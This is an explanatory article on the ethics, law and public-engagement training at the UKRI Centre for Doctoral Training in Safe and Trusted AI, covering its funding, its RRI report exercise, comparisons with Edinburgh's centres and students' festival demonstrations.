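# Responsible research, ethics and law training at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

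## What is the centre, and why does a technical PhD programme teach ethics and law?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) is a four-year PhD programme that King's College London leads in collaboration with Imperial College London. Its students work in the two universities' computing departments and learn to build AI systems whose behaviour people can inspect and check. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together the UK's seven research councils, funded the centre for five yearly intakes from 2019.

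Students learn about the ethical, social and legal implications of AI alongside their technical work. This is partly because the funder would not consider a proposal that lacked training in responsible innovation. It is also because calling a system "safe" or "trusted" makes a claim about people as well as software, and a computer can check only part of that claim.

### A PhD in cohorts

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits PhD students in yearly groups, or cohorts, and trains each group together while every student also pursues a separate research project. In an ordinary PhD, a student works mostly with a supervisor and takes whatever courses the university offers. Funding also differs, according to *CDT 2018 Call* (2018), a presentation from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which ran the competition for new centres. EPSRC gave out about 45% of its doctoral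 funding as block grants, using a formula based on each university's grant income, and universities could spend the grants on PhDs of three to four years. CDTs received a similar share, but universities had to compete for them topic by topic, and every studentship lasted four years.

EPSRC (2018) asked each centre to support at least 50 students over five intakes, with a pool of some 20 to 40 supervisors and formal, assessed coursework. Students were to learn from one another, within and across year groups, throughout the doctorate. In a notice from the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2022), Alex Rader, who joined the STAI CDT in its fourth year, described learning from other students as an attraction of the programme and expected regular meetings with them to improve the research. A centre can also bring a whole year group together for a course in ethics and law that few supervisors in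 logic or software verification could teach on their own.

King's College London announced the centre on 21 February 2019. According to its *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), the first cohort would arrive that September and around 65 students would join over the programme's lifetime. Michael Luck, a computer scientist and dean at King's, was the first director. Elizabeth Black, previously co-director, was director by November 2023.

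UKRI contributed the £100 million to 16 AI centres at 14 universities. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* says project partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million, for about 1,000 students over eight years. The purpose was mainly industrial. Times Higher Education traced the investment to a government review of the AI industry, led by the computer scientist Wendy Hall, which had stressed spending on skills.

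UKRI paid for only some of the places. EPSRC limited its contribution to each centre to the equivalent of 40 students' fees, stipends and research costs, according to the slides from its *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), a briefing for applicants. A plan for 65 students therefore left the universities, companies and other funders to cover the equivalent of about 25 studentships. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI reports more than £1 million of committed industry funding.

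Recruitment seems to have gone roughly to plan. The centre planned for 65 students across five cohorts, an average of 13 a year. It reports 11 students in its second cohort (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020), and 14 in its fourth and 20 in its fifth (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023), a total of 45. If the first and third cohorts each met EPSRC's expected minimum of ten, the centre reached its planned 65. It also has "aligned" students, who join in its community without belonging to one of the five cohorts.

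### The funder's condition

Training in responsible innovation was one of the minimum requirements of the 2018 competition. EPSRC warned applicants at the town meeting that UKRI would reject, without further assessment, any proposal that lacked it. The requirement also applied to the AI centres, because UKRI's call for them (UKRI, 2018) used the conditions of the wider EPSRC competition, except for a rule about subject matter that it relaxed for some proposals.

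EPSRC required centres to train all students in both the general subject and the issues particular to their field, but let each centre decide how much training was a "proportionate response" to its vision and topic. The town meeting slides give one-day workshops as an example of something a centre could charge to its training budget. A centre could probably have formally met the condition with very little training, so the STAI CDT's compliance is almost no evidence of the depth of its teaching.

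### Rules that a computer can check

The centre's technical core is symbolic AI, which King's called "model-based" AI in 2019. A symbolic system represents its knowledge and possible actions as explicit statements that people can read and programs can reason about. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, and nobody can find the rule it follows by inspecting them. The core research areas in the 2019 announcement include verification, logic, automated planning (working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and argumentation (setting out reasons for and against a conclusion).

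For example, suppose a hospital robot carries medicines in a locked drawer, and the hospital's rule is that *the drawer is open only while a nurse's badge scan is valid*. The designer describes the robot by its location (pharmacy, corridor or ward), whether the drawer is open, and whether there is a valid scan. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states. Three of them break the rule, because the drawer can be open without a valid scan in any of the three locations. The robot starts with the drawer shut and no scan. It can open the drawer only after a scan, and moving to another location cancels the scan.

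A checking program follows every possible sequence of actions and finds that the sequence "scan, open, move" leaves the robot rolling down the corridor with its drawer open and no valid scan. The designer adds a condition that the robot may move only when the drawer is shut. The program runs again and finds that no sequence leads to any of the three bad states, which proves the rule for every plan the robot could make.

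The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI means this when it says that developers can verify explicit models and guarantee that solutions based on them are safe and correct. The guarantee covers only what the model includes, so if the latch sticks or one nurse borrows another's badge, the medicine may still go astray even though the proof holds. Students have also applied verification beyond symbolic systems. Patrick Henriksen, the centre's first graduate, wrote a thesis on the verification, training and repair of neural networks.

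### From "trusted" to "trustworthy"

In the 2019 announcement, King's College London called a system safe if "some assurance can be provided about system behaviour", and trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions and in the reasons for them. By December of that year, a King's College London leaflet, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, had tightened the definition of safety to require assurance about the *correctness* of a system's behaviour. It had also loosened the definition of trust, which now required that an average user could feel confident in the system and in how it reached decisions, but did not mention reasons.

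The centre's website now uses a different word and a stricter test, calling a system *trustworthy* if the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in it. King's College London still uses the older sentence to describe the centre on a departmental page, but outsiders have picked up the newer wording. It appears in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*, a directory entry from October 2026.

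The two-word difference between the definitions matters. A robot with a soothing voice and a famous maker might meet the leaflet's definition, since users could easily feel confident in it. The newer definition requires somebody to decide whether that confidence is deserved, and to do so they need a standard to judge the robot against.

Verification supplies only part of the standard. Suppose the same robot has two deliveries to make. Ward A is two minutes from the pharmacy, Ward B is ten, and the wards are ten minutes apart. If the robot visits A first, A waits 2 minutes and B waits 12, a total of 14. If it visits B first, B waits 10 minutes and A waits 20, a total of 30. A planner set to minimise total waiting sends the robot to A first, and a proof can show that no other plan has a lower total.

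Suppose the patient on Ward B is in pain. The designer can give that patient's minutes a weight, *w*, so that the two totals become 2 + 12*w* and 20 + 10*w*. The second is smaller only when *w* is greater than 9, so the robot goes to the patient in pain first only if somebody has decided that a minute of that patient's waiting counts for more than nine minutes of the other's. Choosing *w* is a judgement about whose interests matter and how much, which no theorem can settle. A designer who never thinks about it still makes that judgement, by leaving *w* equal to 1.

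Data protection law also applies to the robot's delivery log, which shows which patients received which drugs. The law affects who may read the log and how long the hospital may keep it. A checker can enforce a rule that deletes the log after 30 days, but it cannot determine whether 30 days is lawful. What counts as harm is also unsettled. A late dose surely counts, but it is less clear whether a porter's lost job does, or the unease of a patient who would rather have seen a person. The phrase "average user" does not help much with these cases, because the robot's users are nurses and pharmacists, while the people with most at stake may be patients who never operate it.

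### Responsible research and innovation

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a method for raising such questions while research is under way. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) is one of its founding statements and grew in part out of a publicly funded project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The framework's four dimensions are anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC took advice from all three researchers and formally committed to its own framework in October 2013. Richard Owen describes this process in *The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's Commitment to a Framework*.

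EPSRC defines RRI as a process that promotes science and innovation that are "socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest". It expresses the four dimensions as the verbs anticipate, reflect, engage and act, abbreviated to AREA. Its call document uses the name "responsible innovation" to avoid confusion with a European Commission programme that used RRI for a broader set of themes. The process includes ethics, regulation and public engagement but is not limited to them.

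A PhD student writing the planner for the hospital robot would *anticipate* by describing what might follow if the planner worked and hospitals bought it. EPSRC says this is exploration, not prediction. Some of its prompts for doctoral projects fit this case closely: whether a new robot could affect jobs, whether a use of data could raise data protection problems in another setting, and whether an algorithm could need a very large amount of power. The student might add that the planner could always leave distant wards until last, or that nurses could stop checking the drawer once the robot has been right for a month.

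To *reflect* is to question the project itself, including why deliveries should be automated at all, when porters also notice a patient who has fallen, and why the student chose to minimise total waiting time. Perhaps earlier planning papers used that measure, or an industrial sponsor wanted a fast demonstration. EPSRC asks researchers to examine their motives, their assumptions and what they do not know, and the unexamined *w* = 1 is one such assumption.

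The student then has to *engage*, which means discussing these questions with people outside the laboratory. Nurses may know that a two-minute delay is harmless on one ward but serious on another. Porters and patients will have their own views, and a hospital lawyer may object to the log. Public engagement is part of this step, and it can fail if the student only explains the robot without asking any questions.

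Finally, to *act* is to change the research in response to the answers. If the nurses want every urgent delivery to arrive within 11 minutes, the student can write that into the planner as a hard rule. Going to A first would break the rule, because B would wait 12 minutes, so the planner has to choose the other route. The checker can prove that it always will in such a case. Ward A then waits 18 minutes longer, which is a reason to have asked people there as well. Some concerns cannot be resolved within one doctorate. EPSRC accepts that a redesign may be impossible, and suggests that students then identify who should deal with the problem and when, perhaps through a later project or licence terms.

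The last step is what ties RRI to the centre's technical work, because it can turn a value that people have argued over into a constraint that a machine can verify. It is also the hardest step to bring about through teaching. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study that surveyed and interviewed EPSRC-funded researchers and PhD students, started from the premise that there was little empirical work on whether such training changes design practice.

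### What King's promised in 2019

The February announcement covers the wider implications of AI in one sentence, in which King's committed to training researchers in what AI means for society, including its implications for "legislation and regulation" and for different industries and uses. King's also listed law, ethics and philosophy among the related fields of expertise the centre could draw on outside its core research areas. It did not give teaching hours, name teachers or mention assessment.

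In the December leaflet, King's College London went further and promised students "a deep understanding of ethical, societal, and legal implications of AI", in research and in industry. It argued that even AI systems that perform to a high standard of correctness often do not explain their decisions to users, and may ignore social norms or carry bias from their data. It therefore conceded that people can have good reason to distrust a correct system.

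Neither text commits students to changing their own research in light of what they learn, and a student could understand the legal implications of a planner without changing it. The centre came closer to the fourth step of RRI in a call for applicants that Meroño Peñuela circulated in November 2021, for about 12 funded places starting in September 2022. According to the call, graduates would be able to consider the implications of AI systems "in a deep and serious fashion" and would recognise this as "a key part of the AI development process".

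## What are students taught about responsibility, ethics and law, and who teaches it?

The centre trains students in three areas: technical skills, responsible research and innovation (RRI) for AI, and transferable skills such as entrepreneurship. The best-documented part of the RRI training is a compulsory short course in the first year. After the course, each student writes a report of up to three pages on the RRI issues in their own PhD and revises it every year. One sociologist, Christine Aicardi, designed and ran both the course and the reporting exercise while employed at a tenth of full-time hours. The centre also lists training in the philosophy and ethics of AI but has published almost nothing about it, and I found no public record of a law course.

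### The curriculum

STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, a description for applicants, lists ten "typical" training activities. Besides the ones below, they include public engagement training, entrepreneurship training and internships.

| Activity | Public detail | Named teacher | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical training | Five-part series on model-based techniques (2020–21) | None | Not stated |
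| Introduction to RRI | Short course in the first year | Christine Aicardi | Yearly report, unmarked |
| RRI workshops | Themes from the centre's field, for second- and third-years | Christine Aicardi | Not stated |
| Philosophy and ethics of AI | Title only | None | Not stated |
| Diversity and inclusion | Mentoring, group dynamics, inclusive research practice | None | Not stated |
| Group project | Run with industrial partners | None | Not stated |
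| Hackathon | Challenges developed with industrial partners | None | Not stated |
| Seminars and masterclasses | "Broad-ranging" topics in safe and trusted AI | Varies | Not stated |

Of these, only the introduction to RRI is explicitly compulsory, though some of the others were probably compulsory in practice, since they were on the timetable for a whole year group. The centre does not state the teaching hours for any of them.

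The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI described that timetable for its second cohort, which started in October 2020. In the first semester, students had diversity and inclusion training, the technical series and an introduction to the group project. In the second semester, they had RRI and a journal club. Students had therefore worked on their projects for some months before anyone formally taught them to question their projects' aims.

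Companies had more visible influence on the curriculum than lawyers or philosophers did. The centre designed the programme with input from its industrial partners, who also supply problems for the group project and the hackathon. STAI CDT reported that the first cohort's project was with Royal Mail, on using AI and telemetry data to improve trustworthiness. Such a project could raise many ethical and legal questions, since telemetry from a delivery van also records what its driver does, but the centre has not said whether students had to address them.

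Law is the most obvious gap. King's promised in 2019 that students would gain a deep understanding of AI's legal implications, and the centre counts law among the two universities' related expertise, but neither the ten activities nor the 2020–21 timetable includes it. Aicardi may have covered data protection in the RRI course, a visiting lawyer may have given a masterclass, and students could have taken other courses at King's or Imperial. None of these would amount to the training in law that the 2019 promise seemed to imply.

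### The three-page report

Aicardi trained in applied mathematics and computer science and worked for many years in the technology industry before taking a PhD in science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. According to her King's College London staff profile, *Christine Aicardi*, she joined the Department of Global Health & Social Medicine in 2014 and became RRI lead for two doctoral centres, the STAI CDT and another in medical imaging.

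*Assessing responsible innovation training* (Stahl, 2023) collects accounts from people who run such courses, including Aicardi's account of her two centres. She says the funders' guidelines left a lot open. The centres' managers were very willing to support her but could offer little help in developing the training, because they had a limited understanding of RRI's concepts. She therefore seems to have developed most of the RRI training's content herself.

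Aicardi modelled the report on "impact", a term from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's periodic assessment of university research. In the framework, impact means an effect on the economy, society, health or the environment beyond academia, and universities write case studies to demonstrate it. She wanted each student to finish with a kind of mock case study about their own PhD. She thought this would be useful in academia or industry, and that students would be more willing to do something useful even if they did not enjoy it.

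At the end of the first year, students draft an "RRI self-assessment and action plan". Aicardi comments on the draft and meets each student individually to discuss what they could do. A year later, students revise the plan to reflect changes in their research, their outlook and the activities they have taken part in. The cycle repeats until the end of the PhD. The final version, which goes into the thesis as an appendix, also lists actions that the student thinks are warranted but could not fit into the project.

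The student writing a planner for a hospital robot might admit in the first report that the planner treats a minute of waiting as equally important for every patient, and propose asking some nurses whether it should. In the second report, the student would have to say whether they had asked the nurses and whether the planner had changed. ORBIT, a training company that also contributed to the article, has taught a one-day introduction to RRI to about 2,000 doctoral students and supervisors at 28 CDTs. A centre that relied on that day alone would have done much less than the STAI CDT, because a single workshop cannot follow up on what students propose.

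But little depends on the report. Aicardi had not planned to mark it, because she thought marks were against the spirit of the exercise, though EPSRC wanted them. By 2023 she had settled for a compromise in which the centre's director or a panel of managers would comment on the report's quality. The report plays no part in the viva, the oral examination that decides whether a student gets the PhD. Aicardi thought it would be unfair to include it, partly because students depend heavily on their supervisors' interest and the resources they are given.

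That seems right, but the bigger problem it points to is that the exercise requires nothing of supervisors. Aicardi says this made the exercise less able to raise uncomfortable questions about the centre. If the robot student's supervisor isn't interested in what nurses think, the student can write three thoughtful pages each year without changing the planner.

The Horizon CDT, which trains students in the digital economy, tied RRI more closely to the research. Its students take a seven-month module and include a statement on responsible innovation in their PhD proposal, which is reviewed in their first year. Reviewers therefore read about the responsibility issues alongside the research plan, before most of the research is done.

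Aicardi also had little time. A tenth of a full-time year of about 220 working days is 22 days. With an average of 13 students in each of four year groups, the STAI CDT would have had about 52 students at once, which leaves roughly three hours per student per year before subtracting the time she needed to prepare and teach classes. She warns that the method is time-consuming and works only for cohorts of a reasonable size. It also needs a tutor who knows the students' field well, as she does.

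Aicardi found the reports uneven but was pleasantly surprised by their overall quality. Several students seemed to find the exercise much more interesting than they had expected, and some asked her for advice on other activities, such as promoting the decolonisation of computer science research in their department. These are a teacher's impressions of her own course, formed before any cohort had finished it, and Aicardi acknowledges that RRI specialists like her have a stake in how such training is judged. Her account is decent evidence that some students took the work seriously, but it provides little evidence of whether they built anything differently.

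### How Edinburgh's centres compare

The University of Edinburgh has published more about what its students learn. One of its centres requires a second-year course called "Case Studies in AI Ethics", according to the university's *Responsible Research and Innovation*. At its Biomedical AI centre, which was funded in the same round as the STAI CDT, a team of social scientists leads training throughout the PhD, beginning with a module called "Foundations in Responsible Research & Innovation". The university's *UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training* lists three contacts for this training, whereas the STAI CDT had one person for a tenth of the week.

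Two newer Edinburgh centres go further. AI4BI CDT, which also works on biomedical AI, sets out the topics of three RRI modules and adds others on ethics and governance, including one called "AI Regulation". Its students write case studies about ethical challenges in their own research, test them on other students, supervisors and people outside the university, and then add them to the Turing Commons, an online collection that others can use. The STAI CDT's reports have a similar purpose, but they appear at the back of a thesis, where few people will read them.

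The other newer centre, in responsible natural language processing, has a "Law Lead", Lachlan Urquhart. Edinburgh Law School's *Call for PhD studentships at the Responsible NLP Centre for Doctoral Training* (2024) lists six more supervisors from the law school.

The STAI CDT is more fairly compared with Edinburgh's Biomedical AI centre than with centres that opened five years later, when funders had begun to ask for assessable coursework in responsible innovation. Neither centre's descriptions give teaching hours, so Edinburgh's students may not have spent much longer on ethics, but an applicant there could at least find out what they would study.

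### Teachers, directors, advisers and speakers

The founding leadership came from computing. STAI CDT's *People* lists Michael Luck as founding director, Alessio Lomuscio as founding deputy director, and Natalia Criado, Daniele Magazzeni, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni as founding co-directors. Two later co-directors, Caitlin Bentley and Martim Brandão, work more directly on the social side of AI. Brandão researches responsible robotics. King's College London has described Bentley as a lecturer in AI education in its Faculty of Natural, Mathematical & Engineering Sciences, so her arrival brought social questions into the leadership but not a law or humanities department.

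Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford sits on the centre's nine-member advisory board, which gives independent advice on the centre's direction. With Carolyn Ten Holter and Bernd Stahl, she wrote *Built in, not bolted on* (2022), a study of the responsible innovation training that directors of new CDTs were setting up in their first year. The centre could presumably ask her to assess its own training, but there is no sign that she taught its students.

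Kate Devlin had a smaller recorded role. King's College London's *Kate Devlin* lists her as Professor of AI & Society in the Department of Digital Humanities. In July 2025 she spoke about working across disciplines at a three-day summer school that the centre co-organised. The other five speakers covered mathematical verification, evaluating language models, language models more generally, fraud detection and coordinating robots, according to STAI CDT's *Safe and Trusted AI Summer School* (2025). More than 60 people attended, including some from other universities and from industry.

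The centre has not publicly named a lawyer or a philosopher among its teachers, though some may have supervised individual students, which is harder to see from outside. In King's College London's *Reimagining AI Futures*, Elizabeth Black, the centre's director, calls for a "fundamental shift" in how universities train AI experts and says that the centre bridges the technical and the social. Judging by the public evidence, Aicardi did most of the teaching that connected the two.

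### Reading group, conference and sandpit

Jazon Szabo and Mackenzie Jorgensen, two of the centre's PhD students, started an online AI ethics reading group in spring 2021 because they wanted more conversations across disciplines about AI's effects on society. The group grew in autumn 2022, when they began to meet in person and invited students from other departments and nearby universities. They told STAI CDT in an interview that they met every other week because of the growing interest. While the in-person meetings paused for the summer, they ran an international version online.

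The organisers' favourite readings give a better idea of what students discussed than anything the centre has published about its philosophy and ethics training. One paper is about what Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition centred on people's ties to one another, could contribute to AI ethics. The students chose it because machine ethics often concentrates on Western philosophy. Another is about the dangers of prediction algorithms in public administration, and Paul Waller, a co-author, came to present it. The organisers also recommended a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models.

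One philosophy student liked the subject so much that she wrote her undergraduate thesis on it and went on to a master's. As their final year approached, Szabo and Jorgensen planned to concentrate on the online group and handed leadership of the reading group to two younger PhD students, Zoe and Michelle. Because attendance was voluntary, the reading group probably attracted the students who needed it least.

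Jorgensen and another student, Gabriele La Malfa, also ran a series of lunchtime discussions on identity and social justice.

The centre and two other AI CDTs organised a conference in Bath on 28–29 October 2025. It included a session called "Engaging with policy influencers", chaired by Matt Barker, an STAI student. Tom Williams, from the UK Parliament, explained how research informs law-making and how academics can contribute to select committees, the groups of parliamentarians who scrutinise government. Bessie O'Dell described how the UK AI Security Institute works within government and how its research reaches policymakers.

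At the same conference, Bentley led a workshop on the difficulties of interdisciplinary research. According to STAI CDT (2025), students worked on practical ways to bridge differences between fields. In the closing talk, Brandão argued that responsible AI researchers should not only anticipate impacts and add safeguards, but also observe and involve people, criticise their own assumptions and contest power. Requiring a three-page report cannot ensure that researchers meet this more demanding standard.

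The centre made responsibility part of a technical exercise at a "sandpit", a short, intensive event for developing research proposals, held from 28 to 30 April 2026. Second- and third-year students formed their own teams to work on AI safety in the communications sector. Experts described problems and research gaps, and the teams then had two days to design projects. According to STAI CDT (2026), every team considered diversity and responsible innovation throughout.

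Several groups proposed ways to protect vulnerable people, especially the young, from the harms of chatbots and of algorithms that keep showing users more of the same. Another looked at how compressing an AI application to run on a phone can change its behaviour or weaken its safeguards. One of the judges represented Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The format suits the centre well because students had to think about users while they could still change the technical design. The results were proposals, and it is too early to know whether anyone will carry them out.

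### STaR-AI

In 2023 the centre's leaders proposed a successor with a broader team, the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). Black led the bid, with five colleagues from King's and three from Imperial. The King's group included Bentley, the legal scholar Dan Hunter and Paul Luff, who studies how people use technology at work.

The outline proposal, which UKRI (2023) published in summary, included training in social science, law and philosophy. It also promised supervision across disciplines and personalised training plans for students without a background in computer science. Students would learn data-driven as well as symbolic AI, and how to combine them. The applicants evidently thought such a centre needed more than the STAI CDT had offered.

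UKRI invited 32 outline proposals, including STaR-AI, to the next stage, with a deadline of 13 July 2023. That autumn it announced £117 million for 12 centres (Edinburgh Law School, 2023). STaR-AI was almost certainly not one of them. The name now belongs to a King's Prize Doctoral Programme. King's College London says this programme builds on the earlier centre, and mentions UKRI only in connection with that centre. Imperial is no longer a named partner. The programme's specialists come from King's departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and from its law school.

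According to Prospects' course listing, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training*, the old centre, the STAI CDT, normally expected a distinction at master's level in computer science or a related discipline, although it considered exceptions. STaR-AI welcomes applicants from a wide range of disciplines, so a lawyer or sociologist is no longer an exception, and it gives students multidisciplinary supervision teams.

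Project topics have changed too. The STAI CDT asked students to apply symbolic AI to safety and trust. STaR-AI students can still work on new verification techniques, but they can also study AI's effects on work or new ways for people and AI to collaborate. A student could now write a thesis on the hospital porter's job, which might previously have taken up a paragraph of an RRI report.

This shift began before the new programme. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* (2025) advertised an aligned studentship on "participatory auditing" of AI assistants that help write articles. In participatory auditing, people outside the development team help check a system for harm.

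King's description of the STaR-AI programme does not list its courses. Students will have legal scholars around them and may have one as a supervisor, but it is unclear whether they will all have to study any law.

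## What public engagement is expected of students, and what have they done?

The centre trains every student in public engagement and encourages them to do it, but doesn't require it. Public accounts name about two dozen students who have done some, out of a planned 65, and most of them explained AI to visitors at festivals. A few projects also collected something from the public that could be used in research, but only one is reported to have affected the research. In that project, visitors who made tea with a robot helped two students see how to improve their experiment.

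### Training for all, activities for some

In its programme description, STAI CDT promises all students "innovative public engagement training" and encourages them to involve different groups of people in their research. It has funding for students' activities and works with two parts of King's College London that can help arrange them. One is Science Gallery London, at London Bridge, which connects researchers with artists and local people, according to the university's *Exploring the future of Artificial Intelligence*. The other is King's Culture, the university's arts and culture team.

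The centre's published rules only encourage students to run public engagement activities, so a student could complete the training without running one, although an internal handbook might require more. Students also updated a yearly RRI report with their activities, which put mild pressure on them to take part. The centre has not published the content of the training, its length or the size of the fund.

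STAI CDT gives two reasons for engaging people: to ensure "maximum impact" and "to inform future work". A student can have an impact by explaining finished research to a large crowd, but engagement informs future work only if people tell the student something that the student can act on, as RRI requires.

### Making tea with TIAGo

The King's Festival of Artificial Intelligence, held from 24 to 28 May 2023, attracted over 1,000 people, according to King's College London's *Inspirational, informative and thought-provoking* (2023). Sixteen of the centre's students, probably about a third of those enrolled at the time, helped to run six demonstrations and workshops there.

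Lennart Wachowiak and Peter Tisnikar ran one of the demonstrations with Gerard Canal, a lecturer at King's. Visitors worked with TIAGo, a mobile robot that can pick things up, to prepare a cup of tea. King's College London's *Brewing the future* (2023) advertised the demonstration as an experiment on when a robot should explain its behaviour. Anyone could take part in the arcade at Bush House without registering, and the team planned to repeat it on 14 June.

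A robot that explained every movement would be tiresome, but one that stopped silently with a cup in the air would leave its partner unsure why. The researchers watched visitors' reactions to find out what confused them and, in particular, when they would ask for an explanation.

Wachowiak told STAI CDT (2023) that the festival had let the team collect "crucial data" and identify improvements to the experiment's design. He did not say what the improvements were. He also enjoyed answering young people's questions about how a robot plans, grasps and converses, and said visitors were amused by TIAGo's faults.

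The festival data is difficult to trace any further. Wachowiak later trained a program to detect from people's gaze when they are confused or when an AI agent has made a mistake. He and Tisnikar collected the data for this with a virtual cooking game, according to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak contributes to IEEE and Springer journals* (2025). In 2022 they had already presented work on people's gaze during confusion and errors, so the festival did not start this line of research.

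Wachowiak's 2024 paper, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, addresses almost the same question as the tea demonstration. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation, including robots succeeding, making errors and being unable to do a task. They then indicated whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate. The tea demonstration may have helped Wachowiak plan such studies, but it does not seem to have supplied their data.

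The demonstration still did more than inform visitors, because their behaviour affected how the team would study its question. But they were experimental subjects, and there is no sign that anyone asked them whether they wanted robots in their kitchens.

### Drawings for AHA!

Munkhtulga Battogtokh's project AHA! (Art, Human & AI) grew partly out of a seminar at the centre about a well-known weakness of image recognition. An AI model will label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too slight for people to notice. The informal explanation is that the model relies too much on non-essential information. According to STAI CDT's *Munkhtulga Battogtokh’s project AHA! features in two upcoming exhibitions on AI* (2023), this made Battogtokh wonder what "essence" was. He had been interested in the question since his early teens, when he saw a documentary about how Eastern artists broke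 the rules of realism without losing the essence of their subjects.

He worked with the painter Alice White on pieces for two exhibitions. "Perspective Spaces" was part of *Bringing the Human to the Artificial*, which the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and King's Culture presented at Bush House from 2 May to 30 June 2023. King's College London's *Bringing the Human to the Artificial* (2023) describes the piece as a large lenticular print, which changes as the viewer walks past. White said that such prints reveal "layers of meaning" as they shift.

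Science Gallery London commissioned the other piece, "What is essence?", with support from the centre. It was part of *AI: Who's Looking After Me?*, an exhibition that ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Visitors could look for signs of bias in how image-generating programs had depicted people. They could also draw on tablets. According to Science Gallery London's *What is essence?* (2023), this would help researchers understand what machines should pay attention to and what they should ignore.

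Such drawings could plausibly be useful. Suppose 100 visitors each sketched a panda in a few lines and 90 of them included the dark patches around its eyes. The patches would then be a good candidate for part of what people see as a panda's essence. If a model changed its answer while the patches stayed the same, a researcher would have reason to suspect it was relying on something else.

Whether the drawings had any such use is unknown. King's College London reports that more than 30,000 people visited the exhibition and its events (*Science Gallery London AI season attracts 30,000 visitors*, 2024), but the exhibition included 13 collaborations and King's does not say how many people used the tablets. On the project's page, AHA!, Battogtokh invites visitors to take part in the research but reports no results. His PhD was about systems that communicate in human language, and his papers from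 this period are about classifying text, so the drawings would have had little direct bearing on his thesis.

### Young people and Utopia Now!

Utopia Now! had the most ambitious aims for public influence of any project the centre's students joined. Researchers elsewhere at King's launched it in 2019 because they were concerned that work in fields such as AI, robotics and genetics would change the world while few people outside universities had a say. Mennell (2021), in *Utopia Now! Local young people set out their visions for the future*, says the project aimed to develop "more collaborative ways of setting research agendas". Mennell also lists Aicardi, the centre's RRI teacher, among the King's staff connected with it.

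In 2020 the project invited 11- to 16-year-olds from Lambeth and Southwark, the boroughs around King's, to write stories about life in 2070. Mackenzie Jorgensen, one of the centre's PhD students, later met some of the young writers and gave them an AI researcher's view of the good and bad sides of technology, according to STAI CDT's *AI researcher and young writers imagine the future together* (2021).

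Jorgensen and Battogtokh then joined a science fiction workshop at Science Gallery London with Lambeth Carers Hub, a local organisation that supports unpaid carers. STAI CDT (2023) does not say how many people came. The young people told the researchers that social media could disconnect people more than it connected them, and were concerned about data privacy and surveillance. Jorgensen found them "incredibly socially aware" and said the workshop had reminded her why her research on responsible AI mattered.

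Here students heard concerns they had not chosen in advance, which is less likely at a stall with a prepared game. But Jorgensen said the experience boosted her motivation and did not mention any change to her research. To pass on what young people had said, the wider project launched two zines of their work at Theatre Peckham in July 2022 and invited King's researchers to respond, as King's College London's *King's multi-media project showcases young people's hopes and fears for the future* (2022) announced. There is no record of how the centre's students or supervisors responded, if any attended.

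### Games, music and face paint

The other demonstrations mostly informed people. At the 2023 festival, Nathan Gavenski used a game about finding a character in photographs to explain neural networks and bias. Another group let visitors see themselves as doctors, knights or aliens in AI-generated pictures and then try to trick the AI. Alex Rader, Alex Goodall and Tibi Georgescu challenged people to beat an AI at the Atari game Breakout. The AI had practised for the equivalent of about 150 days, but STAI CDT (2023) reports that two visitors beat its score on their first attempt.

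Students often learned more about what people already knew. The group with the picture generator said that many visitors had little awareness of AI's limitations (STAI CDT, 2023), while Gavenski was surprised by how many children could explain what AI was (STAI CDT, 2023). Chiara Di Bonaventura and Michelle Nwachukwu ran half-hour workshops for families, in which children guessed whether a person or an AI had made something. Di Bonaventura said the children looked for errors because they associated mistakes with being human (STAI CDT, 2023).

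Four students ran a similar guessing game with music and said that visitors had strong positive and negative opinions about AI's effects on composing. However, they told STAI CDT (2023) that the topic was outside their areas of expertise. The visitors' opinions were therefore unlikely to change the students' PhD research.

At the 2024 festival, visitors watched a game of *Super Mario Bros.* and guessed whether a person or an AI was playing. According to STAI CDT's *King's Festival of AI* (2024), some expected AI to be perfect, while others did not think it would be much good, which surprised the students. Sam Goring's demonstration that year explored whether AI would be safer if it showed how uncertain it was about an answer, for example before an operation that a patient might not need.

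At an Imperial Lates evening in 2024, Imperial student Maria Stoica helped run a stall where people painted their faces to try to fool facial recognition, an idea borrowed from protesters. Gabriel Freedman, also a student at Imperial, answered questions about whether ChatGPT knows what it is talking about. STAI CDT (2024) reports record numbers for the evening but gives no figure.

At the most recent demonstration, held at the 2026 Great Exhibition Road Festival, 218 people tried to train an AI to stay safe in either a driving simulator or *Pac-Man*, according to STAI CDT (2026). It is the only demonstration with its own participant count. Goodall and Omar Adalat presented it with their research group at Imperial. Visitors chose settings such as the penalty for a safety mistake, watched the AI learn by trial and error, and compared scores on a leaderboard.

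The size of the penalty for a crash can change what an AI learns to do. Suppose overtaking earns a simulated car 10 extra points but causes a crash one time in five. If the penalty is 40 points, overtaking loses an average of 8 points to crashes, less than the 10 it gains, so the AI learns to overtake. If the penalty is 60 points, the average loss is 12 and the AI learns to stay behind. Setting the penalty means trading safety against speed, which is a value judgement, like deciding how much weight the hospital robot's planner gives to a patient's pain.

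The centre reports only that 118 people chose the driving simulator and 100 chose *Pac-Man*. Their choices within the games could have been evidence of how the public makes that trade-off, although people probably take more risks in a game than on a road.

### Explaining AI online

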